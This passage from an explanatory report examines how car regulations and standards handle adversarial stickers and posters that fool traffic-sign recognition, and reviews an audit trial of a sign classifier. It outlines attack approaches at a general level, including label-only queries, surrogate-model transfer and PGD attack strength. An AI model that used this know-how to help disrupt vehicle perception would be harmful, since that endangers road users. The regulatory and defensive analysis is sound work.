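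The annex deals much better with attackers querying a car's computer to design a sticker than with the finished sticker. To get labels from the computer, an attacker has to get past locked ports and protected software, and the annex covers both. But access control can't stop anyone from putting up a finished sticker, including one designed on a public model.

If a listed mitigation isn't relevant or sufficient, as here, the carmaker has to find another appropriate one. The annex says that comparing data from different sources could mitigate manipulation of sensors. That idea would suit this attack, but the annex lists it under different threats, such as falsified mileage and speed records. For a stop sign, the second source would have to be a map or an earlier detection.

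### What an approval authority tests

Before granting approval, the authority or a technical service working for it must test a vehicle. It checks a sample of the security measures, concentrating on risks that the carmaker's own assessment rates as high. The carmaker's rating therefore affects whether anyone outside the company examines a risk. In the illustrative ratings under ISO/SAE 21434 above, a label-only search has a risk of 2 and a transfer attack has a risk of 5. If a carmaker considered only the search, the authority would have little reason to include altered signs in its sample, though it may also test risks with lower ratings.

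The authority tests only whether the carmaker has implemented the measures it documented. If the carmaker defends against altered signs by checking the camera against a map, the authority would not have to show the car an altered sign to confirm that the check runs. The carmaker has a broader duty to test whether its measures are effective. If it relied on adversarial training, it could hardly show that the training works without attacking the model, but it would choose the attack, the number of queries and the pass mark.

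After the sale, the carmaker has to keep monitoring for attacks, deal with those that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe" and report to the authority at least once a year. A working sticker posted online should therefore prompt a response, even if the original assessment gave it a low rating. The vehicle also has to provide data for analysing attempted and successful attacks, but the regulation doesn't specify camera images.

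Recent changes have focused on other issues. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a 2024 amendment improved the explanations of spoofing (faked messages or data). The examples are satellite navigation signals and messages between vehicles, not pictures of signs. The website's summaries of proposals from spring 2026 cover vehicles built in several stages, separate approval of components and risks from companies that operate automated vehicles, but none mentions adversarial inputs.

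### The UN regulation on automated driving

A second UN regulation will cover automated driving systems, which have no human driver to catch a misread sign. The UN's vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the vehicles covered as passenger cars, buses, goods vehicles and two classes of light vehicle.

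The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, isn't in force yet. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the countries in the agreement have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027. Reports that the UN "adopted" it in June refer to the forum's vote, which comes before this legal step.

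Like UL 4600, the regulation relies on a safety case. The manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and must have a safety management system to support that claim. An assessor could ask what happens when someone alters a stop sign, and the manufacturer could answer with results from a label-only attack. No such test appears in summaries of the regulation, although a summary could easily omit one.

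The guidance accompanying the regulation may matter a great deal. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft of this guidance, which explains the requirements and what evidence to provide. A revised version is due at a meeting in September 2026. If the guidance gave an altered sign as an example, approval authorities in different countries would have a reason to ask about such signs.

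A small wording change proposed for the same guidance could affect which incidents manufacturers have to report. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the proposal would replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" (ECU means electronic control unit). A sticker doesn't compromise the unit, which keeps running the right software, but under the new wording a manufacturer could more plausibly report it as a threat to the unit.

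The UN group has also asked to continue work on the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. These amendments could add an explicit adversarial test, but that would take years.

A parallel text, called a global technical regulation, is for countries outside this type-approval agreement, including the United States. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked for public comments on the draft. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* states that the comments are meant to inform the US government's position, including how it might relate to future domestic action. American carmakers would have to follow the text only if the United States put it into its own rules.

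### European type approval and the AI Act

In the EU, a fully automated vehicle needs approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) as well as cybersecurity approval under UN Regulation 155. The EU regulation sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving the automated driving system. Its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. It doesn't cover driver assistance, so it doesn't apply to most cars that read road signs today.

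The EU's AI Act of 2024 appears, at least from its wording, to cover adversarial attacks on car cameras. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against "adversarial examples or model evasion". This would include a sticker on a stop sign, whether the attacker designed it using labels, confidence scores or a surrogate model.

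But Article 15 doesn't apply directly to type-approved cars. The Act reaches them in three steps:

1. AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under certain EU laws and the product needs an independent assessment. A sign detector that makes a car brake could meet this definition.
2. The Act divides those product laws into two lists. Vehicle type-approval law is on the second one, and Article 2 exempts products on that list from most of the Act, including Article 15.
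3. Articles 107 and 109 instead amend the vehicle laws. When the Commission later writes detailed vehicle rules about AI safety components, it has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

For cars, Article 15 applies to the Commission when it writes future rules, so a carmaker can't break it by selling a car whose sign reader is easy to fool. The words "take into account" leave the Commission some freedom. It could adapt the requirement, rely on UN Regulation 155 or ask for a specific test. Article 109 covers the Commission's rules for automated vehicles, so such a test would most likely appear in a revision of Regulation 2022/1426.

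The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, delays the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay makes little immediate difference to cars, because those duties would not have applied to them directly.

### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

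European standards bodies are writing prEN 18282 to show how companies can meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It has been out for comment since 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists a publication date of 12 January 2027. If the EU cites the final standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

That benefit is for AI systems that have to meet Article 15 directly, so it wouldn't help a carmaker get a vehicle approved. The draft can also apply to systems outside the Act's high-risk category, and a carmaker could use it voluntarily or write it into a supplier's contract. The Commission could borrow from the draft when writing new vehicle rules.

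The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition fits the Boundary Attack's faint noise better than it fits physical attacks. GRAPHITE's stickers are much more visible, and a poster that a car reads as a speed limit isn't a slightly changed version of another input. But the draft also covers model evasion, which it defines as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. That definition doesn't limit the size of the change to the input.

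Collecting labels may also count as model theft, which the draft defines to include copying a model by repeatedly submitting inputs and observing the outputs. An attacker who trains a surrogate on a car's labels meets this definition. Using the labels only to improve a sticker doesn't copy the model, although protections against model theft could still hinder the attack.

The draft has a clause on adversarial testing, which covers which attacks are relevant, how to design the test and what the attacker is assumed to know, and a separate clause on acceptance criteria. The assumption about the attacker's knowledge could decide the result. A provider who allowed the attacker only labels and a few hundred queries would make the test easy to pass. A sensible test would give the assessor full access to the model and add a label-only attack to check that the defence isn't merely hiding the gradient.

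If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the documentation. This flexibility is reasonable for a standard that covers products as different as medical software and recruitment tools. It also means that nobody could tell from a provider's claim to follow the standard how large a sticker its sign detector can withstand.

### China's mandatory standard

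China has its own binding standard, GB 44495-2024, *Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity*. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026, and from January 2028 it will also apply to types already approved. Like UN Regulation 155, it requires a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment, but it goes further by setting technical requirements and methods for testing them.

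Those requirements cover external connections, communications, software updates and data. They concern attackers who try to get into the car or interfere with its messages, so they could make it harder to collect labels from the car's computer. Altered road signs don't fit naturally into any of these areas. Even a more detailed cybersecurity standard can leave out the perception model, because the tests follow the usual routes into a computer.

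### What the advisory documents recommend

NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), which updated guidance from 2016, addresses road signs most directly. It recommends that manufacturers consider manipulation of sensor signals, and its examples include "road sign modification", camera blinding and "excitation of machine learning false positives". Appearing attacks aim for such false positives, so the list covers both altered real signs and posters that a car reads as signs. The advice doesn't propose a test or distinguish between attackers who have full access to the model, those who see its confidence scores and those who see only its labels. Still, for a carmaker deciding whether to include stickers in its security analysis, the road sign example is clearer guidance than the general definitions in the binding rules.

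*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Joint Research Centre, includes an attack scenario that uses adversarial changes against sign recognition and lane detection. It covers attackers with and without knowledge of the model, and recommends systematic security validation of AI models throughout their life cycle. The report appeared before the four-car test, when much of the available evidence came from research models. Its scenarios are useful for deciding what to test, but they are weak evidence of how often each attack works on a production car.

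NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which replaced the January 2024 edition, is the clearest on attacker access. It separates attacks that use confidence scores from those that see only the final label, and describes the number of queries as the main difficulty for both. But it is a general guide to machine learning, so it doesn't cover how an attacker would get labels from a car. A security analyst could use its categories to define the attacker, then estimate separately how long each query would take.

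MITRE ATLAS is an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. It has separate entries for optimising an adversarial example with full access to the model, optimising it through queries, and transferring it from another model. The entry for queries covers both score-based and label-only attacks. These entries are precise enough for an analyst to consider queries and transfer separately, which matters because the two got opposite feasibility ratings in the earlier example.

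ATLAS also lists defences, including limiting queries, making outputs less informative and using several kinds of sensor. Their weaknesses in a car are described above. A carmaker that adopts several of these measures without considering where an attacker gets labels could leave the stop-sign problem unchanged.

The UN's vehicle forum has also worked on a draft resolution with guidance on AI in road vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which also describes a related review that identified a possible need for advice on managing data. Better training data could make a sign detector less sensitive to dirt and graffiti, but it wouldn't replace a test in which someone searches for the sticker that disrupts the detector most.

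### An audit with a pass mark

The most concrete proposal comes from Alagarswamy and colleagues at the car-parts supplier ZF, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik. They wrote 50 requirements for AI in vehicles and tested three of them on a traffic-sign assistant, which shows signs to the driver but doesn't control the car.

They chose the sign assistant from ten possible uses of AI, including lane keeping, emergency braking and driver monitoring. They compared these on safety relevance, complexity, ease of attack, resources needed and how well the results would carry over to other uses. The sign assistant had low safety relevance, but it was simple to attack and cheap to build. The other two finalists, lane keeping and detection of road users, matter more for safety, so the choice made the trial easier but meant testing a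 less dangerous failure.

The auditor sets and justifies the parameters for a requirement, describes the test, and then gives a pass or fail verdict. The researchers applied this procedure to a ResNet-18 classifier trained on German road signs. They gave it signs that were already cropped, so they didn't test a detector. They attacked the classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), which the Auto-PGD attack on openpilot is based on.

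| Requirement | Test | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Simulated heavy rain on 2,580 pictures | Accuracy above 90% | 79% | Fail |
| The same requirement, with an attack as the worst case | PGD with a limit of 0.3 | Accuracy above 90% | 21% | Fail |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Review of documents, code and data | Separate datasets | Three separate datasets | Pass |
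| Someone can explain the model's decisions | Map of the most influential pixels, 60 pictures per class | Decision depends on the sign's symbol, colour or shape | Influence mostly at the centre of the picture | Pass |

The model passed the explanation test but failed badly under attack. It relied on the right part of the image, but an attacker could change what it detected there. A map of influential pixels can expose a model that relies on the background, but it can't replace an adversarial test.

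The 21% accuracy also depends on how strong the attack was. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.3 lets each value change by about 76 of 255 brightness steps, which a person would easily notice. A much smaller limit would have given a higher accuracy and might have turned the fail into a pass, so a pass mark for accuracy means little unless the audit also specifies the strength of the attack.

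Alagarswamy and colleagues present the 90% only as an example and expect specialists to adapt it to each system. It would be lenient for a car that acts on signs by itself, since it allows up to one sign in ten to be misread. An average can also hide a serious weakness. A detector might recognise every speed limit sign under attack but miss most stop signs, which an attacker would then target.

The requirement also lets the auditor choose the worst case, so a company could test heavy rain, improve the model until it passed and never run an attack. The researchers write that physical attacks are a larger threat than digital ones like PGD and more important to test against. An audit that reflected this would require both heavy-rain and attack tests, and would use altered signs under simulated changes of distance, angle and light.

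PGD needs the model's gradient, which an auditor can't get from a supplier's closed module. The auditor could use a label-only attack to check the same requirement. Two members of the team, Woitschek and Schneider, built such an attack against sign recognition in the ZF study described earlier.

The team planned next to try all 50 requirements, add another use of AI, and move from simulation to real hardware and industry systems. They also wanted to turn the requirements into a formal technical guideline and take it to standards committees. Such a guideline would give auditors a common method, but it would become a condition of approval only if a regulator adopted it.

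### Could an authority ask for a test now?

None of the binding rules described here explicitly requires an adversarial test of a perception model. An authority applying UN Regulation 155 could still ask for evidence about altered signs. It can refuse approval if the carmaker hasn't assessed all relevant risks, hasn't tested its defences sufficiently or hasn't supplied enough information. If the carmaker lists altered signs as a risk, the authority can include the defences against them in the sample it tests on a vehicle.

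UNECE requires authorities to share their assessment methods and minimum performance levels with one another through a secure database, so some authority may already have a demanding test for sticker attacks that outsiders don't know about. This exchange is also meant to bring national practices closer together. Until it does, a strict authority has limited influence, because countries that apply the regulation generally recognise one another's approvals. A carmaker could therefore seek approval from an authority that tests less strictly for sticker attacks.

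The United States has no approval stage at which regulators could require the test. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. An altered sign would probably get the agency's attention only after researchers demonstrated the problem on a production car or investigators traced a crash to the sign.
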